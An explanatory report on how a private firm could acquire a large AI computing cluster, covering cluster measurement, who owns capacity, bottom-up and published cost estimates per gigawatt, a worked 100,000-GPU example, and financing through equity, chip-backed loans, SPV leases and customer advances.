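# How a private firm could acquire a large AI computing cluster: capital, chip supply and procurement

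## What counts as a large AI cluster, and who owns them

An AI cluster is a group of specialised chips, networked so they can work on one computing job, together with the buildings, cooling and electricity that keep them running. AI companies use clusters to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers over a long pass through data, and then to run the finished models for users (inference). In 2019, government laboratories owned the largest clusters and used them for scientific research. Companies now own most of the world's capacity. The computers at the largest site, in Memphis, Tennessee, can draw more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant.

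How a private firm could get a large AI cluster without government money depends partly on what people mean by having one. A firm that announces a cluster of 100,000 chips may own or rent them, may keep them in one hall or in several states, and may have them running or only on order.

### From chip to power supply

The smallest unit of a cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium respectively. Stacks of fast memory sit beside the processor in the same package to reduce the time it sits idle waiting for data.

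Manufacturers put accelerators into servers and servers into racks, which are steel cabinets a little taller than a person. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs with internal links so fast that software can treat them almost as one large chip. A rack of current Nvidia chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Quartz (2026), so a gigawatt of computers is roughly 7,000 to 8,300 racks. Switches and optical cables join the racks into a cluster.

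The rest is closer to heavy industry. The Memphis site, Colossus 2, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business that Elon Musk founded as xAI and SpaceX later acquired. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks the site through satellite images, drone pictures and company filings. Its page *Colossus 2* lists 121 chillers and a battery plant there in September 2025, when no chips were running yet. Gas turbines stood across the state line in Mississippi. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, instead cools its machines with outside air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 18 working buildings there, each larger than 200,000 square feet according to DataCenterNews.

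### Why the chips must sit close together

Memory is one reason that training a large model takes many connected chips. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes in total, because it also stores corrections and running averages. An Nvidia H100, the standard GPU of 2023 and 2024, holds 80 gigabytes, so this would fill 200 of them before any training data was loaded. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips, which pass partial results to one another during every calculation.

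Engineers also run many copies of the divided model at once, each on its own slice of the data, to get through the data in months rather than decades. After every step, the copies combine their corrections before any starts the next, so fast chips on a slow network spend much of their time waiting. A hundred thousand GPUs scattered across small server rooms therefore cannot do as much training work as a hundred thousand in one hall.

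Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, because each copy of a finished model can answer users independently. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Amazon had spread Project Rainier, a system of one million Trainium2 chips, over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and that most of the chips did inference. Companies can also train a model across several sites, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, think this may become more common as single sites run short of power.

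Clusters have no clear boundary, and published sizes usually describe whole sites. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km) and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings may not be networked together, so the figure for a site is an upper limit on the size of the cluster inside it.

### Measuring size

People measure clusters in chips, H100-equivalents or megawatts. A chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power, because chips differ so much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. On that scale, the nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle in October 2025 came to 300,000 H100-equivalents, while about 440,000 newer Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 2 come to 1.1 million. The conversion relies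 on manufacturers' specifications, and chips may do real work faster or slower than those suggest.

A cluster's power figure depends on which equipment is counted. SpaceX's filing for its share offering described the first group of chips at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GPUs with about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean the GPU servers alone. Epoch puts the IT power, meaning all the computing equipment, at 239 MW. To estimate power for the whole site, including cooling, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by a default of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and 1.4 for everyone else, which would give about 335 MW here. The highest of these three figures is 60% above the lowest, though all describe the same cluster. All three measure capacity, and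 average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that.

With those cautions, the ladder looks like this:

| Date | Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | – | 13 MW, whole site | Pilz and colleagues |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 200,000 | about 300 MW, whole site | Pilz and colleagues |
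| June 2025 | New Carlisle | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 | 300,000 | 398 MW, IT | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | – | 686,000 | 910 MW, IT | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 440,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW, IT | Epoch AI |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 580,000 (from the June ratio) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW, IT | Epoch AI |

Epoch's ranking of 6 November 2026 put New Carlisle first by power, at 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, but a later edition of its overview reversed the order. Epoch reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, so either could be larger. It is much more certain that both are of gigawatt scale.

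Musk's own numbers fit the estimate reasonably well. He said that 550,000 GPUs were working at Colossus 2 as of 25 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Epoch's evidence includes company statements, so this is not quite an independent check. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* gives his forecast for the end of 2026 as about 1.2 million GPUs, twice what Epoch's latest figure implies. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, cautions that nobody outside the company knows how much of SpaceX's capacity around Memphis is running and how much is installed but has no power.

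Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that performance has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, the most powerful cluster in March 2025, had a seventh of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now.

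A "large" cluster here means one with at least 100 MW of IT power in operation, at one site or a few linked ones. Epoch uses roughly the same threshold to decide which sites to track, but measures power at full build-out. In Pilz and colleagues' data, which count whole-site power, the first systems passed 100 MW in 2024. With the hardware used in Colossus 2, 100 MW supports about 46,000 GPUs, or 116,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would be about 8% as large as the current record holder.

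### Who owns the capacity

No public register of AI clusters exists, so every ownership figure has to be pieced together from other sources. Pilz and colleagues searched the web, company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and Epoch's records of notable AI models, then looked up each candidate's chips, owner and location by hand. They included a system if it was on one campus, used AI chips and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones.

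Companies' share of the computing performance in this collection rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The leading public systems also grew, 1.9-fold a year, but the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. By March 2025, the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus 1.

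The collection covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing performance, including about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. A single missing system could shift the shares noticeably. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems probably make the private share look too low, and its rise from 40 to 80% is too large to be explained by sampling error. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, estimates that Epoch's newer satellite-based data covered 26% of world capacity in March 2026, and thinks few sites larger than the known ones remain unfound.

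Epoch AI has also estimated ownership from chip sales. It uses chipmakers' revenue to estimate how many accelerators were sold, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone holds about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, and Chinese companies together hold just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

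These percentages are less certain than they look. An earlier version from Epoch AI put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds". Chipmakers also record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so the totals include chips that are still weeks or months from running. The remaining 29% includes Chinese buyers, SpaceXAI, neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out accelerators, and many owners whom Epoch does not identify. A newcomer with its own cluster would most likely be among these unidentified owners, the group for which outside estimates are least useful.

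### Owning, leasing and renting

The ownership figures count rented chips under the company that rents them out, so OpenAI barely appears in them. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, probably more than any other AI developer. A firm can acquire a great deal of computing power without buying much hardware, so "acquire" has to cover three different arrangements.

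A firm owns a cluster when it holds title to the chips. It can sell them, pledge them to a lender or rent them out, as SpaceXAI now does to Anthropic and Google, and it bears the loss in value when better chips arrive. A firm leases a cluster when somebody else holds title but gives it control of particular machines for a fixed term. The owner is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them to the user. A firm rents when it buys computing capacity from a provider that keeps and operates the machines, as Anthropic does at New Carlisle, where Amazon owns the chips.

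Several of these arrangements can apply to the same cluster. For the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, a 2025 dataset from Epoch AI quotes an expectation that Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Each company could then have announced the same GPUs as its own capacity, and a reader who added up the announcements would have counted them three times.

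### State backing and the five needs

A cluster has state backing if nobody would build it without public money, public guarantees or government-directed purchases. Permits and tax rules open to every company do not count, and neither does ordinary service from a public body. For example, the US federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, the utility that connected Colossus 2 to its grid, but buying electricity from it on the terms available to other large customers is not state backing.

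Pilz and colleagues use a rule that is easier to apply. They class a private project as mixed if a government supplies more than 25% of its funding. The rule would miss a loan guarantee that costs the state nothing when it is issued but decides whether banks will lend. It also does not count shares that state investors hold in the company itself. Their 80% figure therefore measures ownership by companies, some of which may have had public help.

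Whichever route it takes, a private firm needs money, chips, a contract, a powered site and legal clearance. The largest clusters cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppliers decide which customers get scarce chips and when, so money alone does not secure them. The contract settles who owns the machines, who may use them and who pays if they stand idle. The site needs enough electricity when the chips arrive, because they lose value even while unpowered. Legal clearance mostly concerns US export controls, which limit where advanced accelerators may go and who may have them. A firm that rents can leave the chips and the site to its provider, but it then depends on a company that may also be its competitor.

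## Cost estimates for a cluster

Nvidia and the companies that assemble its racks negotiate prices with each customer and don't publish them, so anyone outside a deal has to estimate a cluster's cost by adding up its parts. Published estimates for a gigawatt of capacity mostly range from $30 billion to $60 billion. On similar assumptions, 100,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs and a building to house them would cost about $17 billion.

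### How a bottom-up model works

A bottom-up model starts with a size, usually in megawatts, and a choice of chip. Dividing the available power by the power draw of one rack gives the number of racks, and multiplying that by the price of a rack gives the cost of the computers. The modeller then adds the cost of the network, the building, and the power and cooling equipment, mostly estimated in dollars per megawatt. Running costs are calculated separately and include electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and water. A full yearly cost also includes a share of the upfront cost, because the owner has to replace the chips within a few years.

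Epoch AI has published a model of this kind for a data centre that a US hyperscaler owns and runs. It has 1 GW of IT power, all of it for Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, the generation before the newest. The lines are as follows:

| Cost line | How Epoch estimates it |
|---|---|
| Servers and network | The number of GB200 racks that 1 GW supports, at public price estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis |
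| Building | Turner & Townsend's construction cost index for the main US markets, including 7–10% extra for liquid cooling |
| Substations | Sizes based on the utility Dominion Energy, unit costs from the grid operator MISO |
| Outside fibre | Distance times cost per kilometre, plus equipment at retail prices |
| Land | Acres per megawatt at 18 large sites, at the average price of data centre land in October 2024 |
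| Electricity | 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour; the site draws 1.14 times its IT power and runs at 71% of capacity on average |
| Maintenance | A lifecycle estimate, compared with company filings |
| Staff | Headcount from a Boston Consulting Group analysis, wages from Glassdoor |
| Taxes | Property and payroll taxes, less estimated tax breaks; no sales tax, because most states exempt the equipment |
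| Water | Average use at AI data centres, at the average US commercial price |

The electricity line can be reproduced by multiplying one gigawatt by 1.14 and 0.71, which gives an average draw of 809 MW, or 7.1 terawatt-hours a year. At Epoch's price, that electricity costs about $590 million a year.

Epoch converts construction costs to yearly costs by multiplying them by a capital recovery factor, the equal yearly payment that repays one dollar with interest over the life of the asset. For an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). Epoch uses 0.24 for servers and network and 0.13 for the building. A five-year loan at about 6.4% interest would give a factor of 0.24, so racks that cost $1 billion add $240 million a year. Because land does not wear out, Epoch charges only the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

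The total is $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $8.5 billion for the gigawatt. Electricity is about 7% of that. The assumed life of the chips affects the total far more than electricity does. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven, a difference of about ten times the electricity bill.

Epoch's assumptions suit a hyperscaler better than a newcomer. They include an industry-average cost of capital, grid power for the whole site and tax breaks like those large data centres have obtained. A young company usually pays more to borrow. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reported that yields on bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave had approached 15%. At that rate the five-year factor is 0.30, which adds about $60 million a year for every $1 billion of racks.

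### The published figures per gigawatt

In 2025, Bernstein, a brokerage that sells research to investors, estimated that a gigawatt of GB200 capacity cost about $35 billion, while Nvidia had given investors a figure of $50–60 billion per gigawatt. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein's estimate was $5.9 million per rack, with $3.4 million for the computers and $2.5 million for the building and equipment around them. Bernstein thought Nvidia's higher figure was based on later, more expensive chips.

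Bernstein's June 2026 revision, *AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), estimates the cost of a one-gigawatt site filled with Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, Nvidia's newest, which draw up to 220 kW each. It assumes that racks take 78% of the site's power and that cooling, losses and other computing equipment take the rest. Each rack then needs 281 kW of site power, so a gigawatt supports 3,557 racks. At $9.1 million each, the racks cost $32.3 billion. Land, the building, and electrical and cooling equipment add $15 billion, for a total of $47.3 billion.

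The same table puts GB200 capacity at $40.5 billion per gigawatt, up from $35 billion in the 2025 analysis. Most of the increase comes from flash storage, which rose from about $20,000 to $832,000 per rack. Rasgon and colleagues say that flash was 75% cheaper a year earlier, but that accounts for only a fourfold rise, and the estimate rose about fortyfold. The 2025 flash figure works out to a cent per gigabyte and was probably wrong, so the $35 billion estimate was most likely too low even when it was published.

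Several more estimates followed. El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026) covers a June speech by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. 莊's *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！五大雲端巨頭2028年資本支出衝1.4兆美元* reports Morgan Stanley's July estimates. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that Bernstein cut its figures in October. Bloomberg published a scenario for a site near Abilene, Texas, the same month, and Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) describes it.

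| Date | Estimate by | $ billion per GW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nvidia | 50–60 | Investing.com |
| November 2025 | Bernstein | 35 (GB200) | Investing.com |
| June 2026 | Nvidia | 50–60 now, 80–100 "soon" | El Financiero |
| June 2026 | Bernstein | 40.5 (GB200), 47.3 (Vera Rubin) | Rasgon and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 35 (GB200), 39 (GB300), 49 (Vera Rubin), 27 (Google's TPUv7), 20 (Amazon's Trainium3) | 莊 |
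| October 2026 | Bernstein | 34.6 (OpenAI's own chip) to 39.5 (Vera Rubin) | 金融界 |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg | 30 | Exame |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | 50 | Asianet Newsable |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different chips. Moving from GB200 to Vera Rubin adds $7 billion per gigawatt in Bernstein's June figures and $14 billion in Morgan Stanley's. The estimates are much lower for chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, partly because the buyer avoids Nvidia's profit margin, which Bernstein put at about 29% of all spending on a GB200 data centre.

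The estimates also differ partly because the sources define a gigawatt differently. Bernstein means the power of the whole site, while Epoch means IT power. Bernstein assumes that a site draws 1.15 times its IT power, so its $47.3 billion becomes about $54 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If Huang means IT power, his $50–60 billion agrees with Bernstein's June estimate. Broadcom and AMD's lower figures of $15–20 billion per gigawatt cover only the part they could hope to sell.

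Building costs are also uncertain. Bernstein carried over $15 billion per gigawatt from its earlier work, while Morgan Stanley allows $16–19 billion for the newest systems because electrical equipment, materials and skilled workers are scarce. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates $17.6 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, and says construction costs have risen 21% since late 2024. Bernstein's number therefore looks low, and its October revision may have lowered it further. The revision puts the total cost of a gigawatt at $39.5 billion, but the new rack price of $7.52 million would bring it to $41.7 billion if everything else were as in June.

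Nvidia has an interest in a high estimate, since a higher cost per gigawatt implies a larger market for its products. In Berlin, Huang used his $50 billion estimate to promote a faster way of installing equipment. He claimed that a gigawatt earns $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay postpones $10 billion of revenue. His estimate of current cost has barely changed since August 2025, although memory prices have multiplied, which suggests that it is a round number he uses in speeches. Bernstein's disclosures list Nvidia as a paying client and CoreWeave as an investment-banking client. These relationships are a reason to read its share recommendations with care, but it is unclear whether they would bias an estimate of cost per gigawatt upward or downward.

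In June 2026, the chairman of Foxconn, which builds Nvidia's racks, cited a cost of $47 billion per gigawatt and 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each (董, *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*). These are Bernstein's numbers, so his statement is not independent support for them.

### A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs

In October 2026 SpaceX was trying to borrow $40 billion for Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX reportedly seeking $40 billion debt package for Nvidia AI hardware* estimated that the loan would buy about 5,000 Vera Rubin racks with 360,000 GPUs. That implies $8 million per rack, or about $111,000 per GPU. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 1,389 racks and cost about $11.1 billion.

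The estimate is not evidence of what SpaceX will pay, because the $8 million is the magazine's own assumption. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*, nobody has disclosed a confirmed price or said how much of the money is for Nvidia equipment. But the $8 million is close to other estimates. Morgan Stanley estimated $7.8 million in May, according to Tom's Hardware, and Bernstein's latest figure is $7.52 million.

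About $55,000 of the $111,000 pays for the GPU, and the rest pays for processors, memory, storage, internal network, cooling and power supplies. The $111,000 probably doesn't cover everything a working cluster needs. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) reviewed purchase orders for GB300 racks, the generation between GB200 and Vera Rubin. The buyer paid just under $5.0 million for a rack at the supplier's loading dock. Getting it working in an existing building would bring the total to about $5.7 million, excluding the main switches and storage that serve the whole cluster. The same 14% increase on Rubin racks would add about $1.5 billion, though the $8 million rack price may already include some of the networking.

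At Bernstein's estimate of 281 kW per rack, the site needs 390 MW. Land, building, power and cooling cost $5.9 billion at $15 million per megawatt. They would cost $4.7 billion at $12 million per megawatt, the low end of Bernstein's range for new top-tier sites, and $7.4 billion at the high end of Morgan Stanley's range.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,389 × $8 million | $11.1 billion |
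| Land, building, power and cooling equipment | 390 MW × $15 million | $5.9 billion |
| **Total to build** | | **$17.0 billion** |
| Yearly share of the racks | $11.1 billion × 0.24 | $2.7 billion |
| Yearly share of the building | $5.9 billion × 0.13 | $0.8 billion |
| Electricity for a year | see below | $0.2–0.5 billion |
| **Total per year** | | **$3.6–3.9 billion** |

The lower electricity figure uses Epoch's price and average load. The higher one uses Bernstein's assumptions of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and full power all year. The average US industrial price in June 2026 was 9.2 cents, according to Data Gravity, which would put the bill for a site on the grid near the low end.

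Maintenance, taxes and wages are additional costs, though wages are small. Rasgon and colleagues report that the largest data centres run with eight to ten people, which is hard to believe because staffing a single post around the clock takes four or five. But even 500 employees at $100,000 each would cost only $50 million a year.

The yearly total is $4.10 to $4.50 per GPU-hour if every GPU runs all the time, and a quarter more at 80% use. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. A firm that rented 100,000 GPUs at that price would spend $17 billion in about 20 months, so building is much cheaper for a firm that can raise the money and keep the GPUs in use.

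### Memory prices and older chips

In August 2026, the companies that build Nvidia's servers told some of its largest customers that prices would rise, in many cases by more than 15%, on systems shipped from early 2027. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*, citing people familiar with the notices, reports that the increase covers both Vera Rubin and the older Grace Blackwell systems (GB200 and GB300). A 15% increase would add $1.7 billion to the cost of the racks in the example, bringing them to $12.8 billion and the whole cluster to $18.6 billion.

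Whether to add the 15% depends on what the $8 million already includes. In June Bernstein expected the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor, to rise from $16.60 to $53 per gigabyte in 2027. A Vera Rubin rack holds 20.7 terabytes, so this alone would add about $750,000 per rack, or about $1 billion for the cluster. Bernstein's $9.1 million already included this rise, so adding 15% to it would count much of the same increase twice.

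Bernstein may have double-counted HBM. It priced the GPU at $55,000 without HBM and added $1.1 million per rack for it. Morgan Stanley used the same $55,000 and about $2 million for memory. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, thought the $2 million covered only memory outside the GPU. Bernstein's estimates for memory and storage outside the GPU total $2.1 million, which fits that reading. If the $55,000 already includes HBM, Bernstein's June estimate falls to $8.0 million and most of the gap with Morgan Stanley's estimate disappears.

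A price of $7.5 million to $9.2 million per rack seems reasonable for delivery in 2027, which puts the racks in the example at $10.4 billion to $12.8 billion. The largest buyers may pay less. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's view that a hyperscaler could pay about $6.7 million for a rack if it bought the memory modules itself, at additional cost.

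Older chips make a cheaper cluster but more expensive computing:

| 100,000 GPUs of type | Racks | Site power | Total to build | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.2 billion | 128 MW | $4.8 billion | 100,000 | $48,000 |
| GB200 | $6.0 billion | 235 MW | $9.5 billion | 250,000 | $38,000 |
| GB300 | $6.9 billion | 250 MW | $10.7 billion | 250,000 | $43,000 |
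| Rubin | $11.1 billion | 390 MW | $17.0 billion | 875,000 | $19,000 |

The H100 and GB200 rows use Bernstein's June figures for price and power. The GB300 row uses Data Gravity's purchase orders and Bernstein's building cost. Rubin has a large lead in peak 8-bit speed, but its advantage in real work may be smaller. By these estimates, a project announced as "100,000 GPUs" could cost $5 billion or $17 billion.

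Prices for older hardware are just as uncertain as prices for new hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts a DGX H200, a server with eight H200 GPUs, at about $450,000, or $56,000 per GPU. Bernstein's table lists the H100 at $32,000. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, so much of the difference is probably because ChinaTalk's figure is a quoted price and Bernstein's is an estimate for large orders.

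### Ten thousand GPUs and one gigawatt

At the same unit costs, 10,000 Rubin GPUs need 139 racks and 39 MW of site power, and cost $1.7 billion in total, including $1.1 billion for hardware. At this size, the firm can rent space in someone else's building, which would cost about $72 million a year at $196 per kilowatt per month, the average wholesale rate that Data Gravity cites. It will probably also pay more per rack. Data Gravity saw small orders of GB300 racks at about $5 million each, whereas Morgan Stanley estimated $4 million for hyperscalers. A similar premium would raise the hardware cost to $1.4 billion, although memory prices rose between those two estimates and may explain some of the gap.

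At $8 million a rack, a cluster with a gigawatt of site power supports 256,000 Rubin GPUs and costs $43.5 billion, while one with a gigawatt of IT power supports 295,000 and costs $50 billion. Costs are not exactly proportional to size, since items such as substations come in large units, but no published model suggests that a larger site saves much per GPU.

Bloomberg's $30 billion estimate for Abilene is the outlier. It includes only $17.1 billion for chips and servers, against $28.5 billion in the example, even though Bloomberg used the upper part of its range of estimates. Bloomberg's scenario may assume cheaper chips. If it assumes Vera Rubin, the two estimates for the same hardware differ by $11.4 billion, nearly as much as the $12.9 billion Bloomberg allows for everything else.

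### Whether the chips are for sale

All of these estimates assume that a supplier will sell the required quantity at the stated price. SpaceX's case suggests that this may not hold. Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, estimates that SpaceX wanted 30,000 Vera Rubin racks for 2027 and may receive 20,000, according to IBTimes UK. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia has confirmed this. If Pu is right, one of the best-funded buyers in the market may get a third fewer racks than it wanted, at a time when memory is short and Nvidia cannot meet demand.

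He projects a world supply of 96,000 racks in 2027. The 1,389 racks in the example are about 1.4% of that, so the cluster is not impossibly large for a newcomer, but a cost model cannot show whether Nvidia would supply one.

Timing also affects the cost. Morgan Stanley says a data centre can now take up to three years to build and bring into operation, so a firm that starts building today will buy most of its chips at prices nobody knows yet. If it instead buys the chips early and the building is late, $11.1 billion of racks, depreciated evenly over five years, lose $185 million of book value for every month they sit idle.

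## What filings and loan terms show about raising the money

The 100,000-GPU cluster in the last example costs $17 billion, and few companies have that much cash. A private firm can spend the profits of another business, sell shares, borrow against the chips, lease chips that somebody else buys, take money from customers before delivery, or ask a supplier to guarantee the debt. Large buyers combine several of these. Most of the public evidence concerns SpaceX and the neocloud CoreWeave, because listed companies have to disclose large debts and private firms mostly don't.

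### Profits and new shares

A firm can avoid borrowing by paying from profits, but large clusters now cost too much for most profitable companies to do this. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has an adjusted EBITDA margin of 63%, according to Fortune (2026). EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it excludes the cost of replacing satellites as they wear out. SpaceX invested $16.4 billion in its AI business in the third quarter of 2026, when the whole group's revenue was $14.6 billion, according to OKdiario's *SpaceX se compromete a alquilar por unos 40.000 millones de dólares* (2026). Because the investment exceeded revenue, that quarter's profits could not have covered it. Starlink helps to fund the clusters mainly by making lenders willing to lend.

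A firm that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing owners then own a smaller part of the company. In January 2026, before SpaceX bought it, xAI raised $20 billion at a valuation of $230 billion, according to the financial software vendor Fintool. The new investors therefore got 8 or 9% of the company, depending on whether the valuation included their money. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026) reports that xAI had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion the previous year.

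Investors will buy shares in a loss-making firm to fund a cluster, but xAI was unusual because its founder had other companies that could support it. Hindustan Times' *Musk Allies to Raise Up to $12 Billion for xAI Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2025, says investors widely believed that Elon Musk would use those companies to rescue xAI if necessary. SpaceX had already put $2 billion into it.

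### Loans against chips and contracts

A neocloud can borrow against its customers' promises to pay. It first signs a multi-year contract to supply a customer with computing power, then usually puts the contract and the GPUs into a subsidiary, which borrows against both. The customer's payments cover interest and principal before any money reaches the parent company, and if the subsidiary defaults, the lender can take the GPUs. Many of these loans are delayed-draw term loans, in which the lender commits to a total at the start and pays it out in stages as equipment arrives, so the borrower doesn't pay full interest on money it doesn't need yet.

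In December 2026, CoreWeave took out a loan of this kind, borrowing $4.35 billion for six years to put GPUs in a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, to serve a contract with Meta. The interest rate was about 3 percentage points over the benchmark, according to the German investor page *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, which takes its figures from two financial news sites rather than the loan documents. Investors had at first expected a rate of 7 to 7.5%, so the final rate was probably close to 7%.

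Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026) puts CoreWeave's total debt at $47 billion after the third quarter, up $11.8 billion in three months. The company expected to invest $37–39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion. It also had a backlog of $132.5 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to fulfil. Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, points out in IT-Online that a backlog is not cash. CoreWeave can only collect most of it by building data centres, and it has to borrow to build them.

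### Leases through a special-purpose vehicle

xAI had few customers whose contracts it could pledge. In June 2025 it borrowed $5 billion and pledged the intellectual property behind its chatbot, Grok, as part of the collateral. Fintool gives the interest rate on its June 2025 bond as 12.5%, about twice what it says established technology companies pay.

For its next cluster, xAI used a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by an ally of Musk, set up a fund that would buy GPUs and lease them to xAI. In a deal like this, investors pay part of the chips' price as equity, and the SPV borrows the rest. The AI firm's rent repays the lenders, and the investors keep whatever is left, including the chips when the lease ends.

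In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI planned to raise $20 billion, with $7–8 billion in equity and up to $12 billion in debt. Nvidia would contribute up to $2 billion of the equity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly signs another blockbuster AI supply deal*. The month before, Musk had publicly denied that xAI was raising any capital. Although he was responding to a different report, about a $10 billion share sale, the denial suggests that his statements about fundraising are weak evidence either way.

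The first official confirmation covered about a quarter of the reported sum. In January 2026 the asset manager Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion purchase of equipment, including GB200 GPUs. Nvidia was an anchor investor in Valor's fund. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of notes issued in February, has the same two amounts, so it may describe a second purchase of the same size or the formal issue of the first. It gives the terms as follows:

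- Lenders supplied $3.5 billion at a fixed 7.375%, due in February 2031. Valor's investors supplied $1.9 billion, or 35% of the total, and would lose their money before the lenders lost any.
- The lease lasts five years and is "triple-net", which means that the user pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes on top of rent.
- SpaceX, which had just acquired xAI, guarantees the lease.

SpaceX later disclosed $20 billion of obligations under AI leases involving Valor in the filing for its share offering, according to Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. At the end of 2025, the company had recorded only $4.5 billion of debt for the Valor lease (Pau and Weinberg, 2026). The figures probably differ because a balance sheet includes a lease only once the equipment has arrived.

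### Customer advances and supplier guarantees

Some customers pay part of the price before the machines exist, and the provider spends the money on chips. Arkady Volozh, chief executive of the neocloud Nebius, said in October 2026 that such advances were helping to pay for a gigawatt of new capacity, according to Asianet Newsable. Nebius was expanding to serve two large contracts, with Microsoft and Meta. An advance costs the provider little, but the customer may lose the money if the provider fails before delivery. A newcomer would have to persuade a customer to take that risk on a company with no track record.

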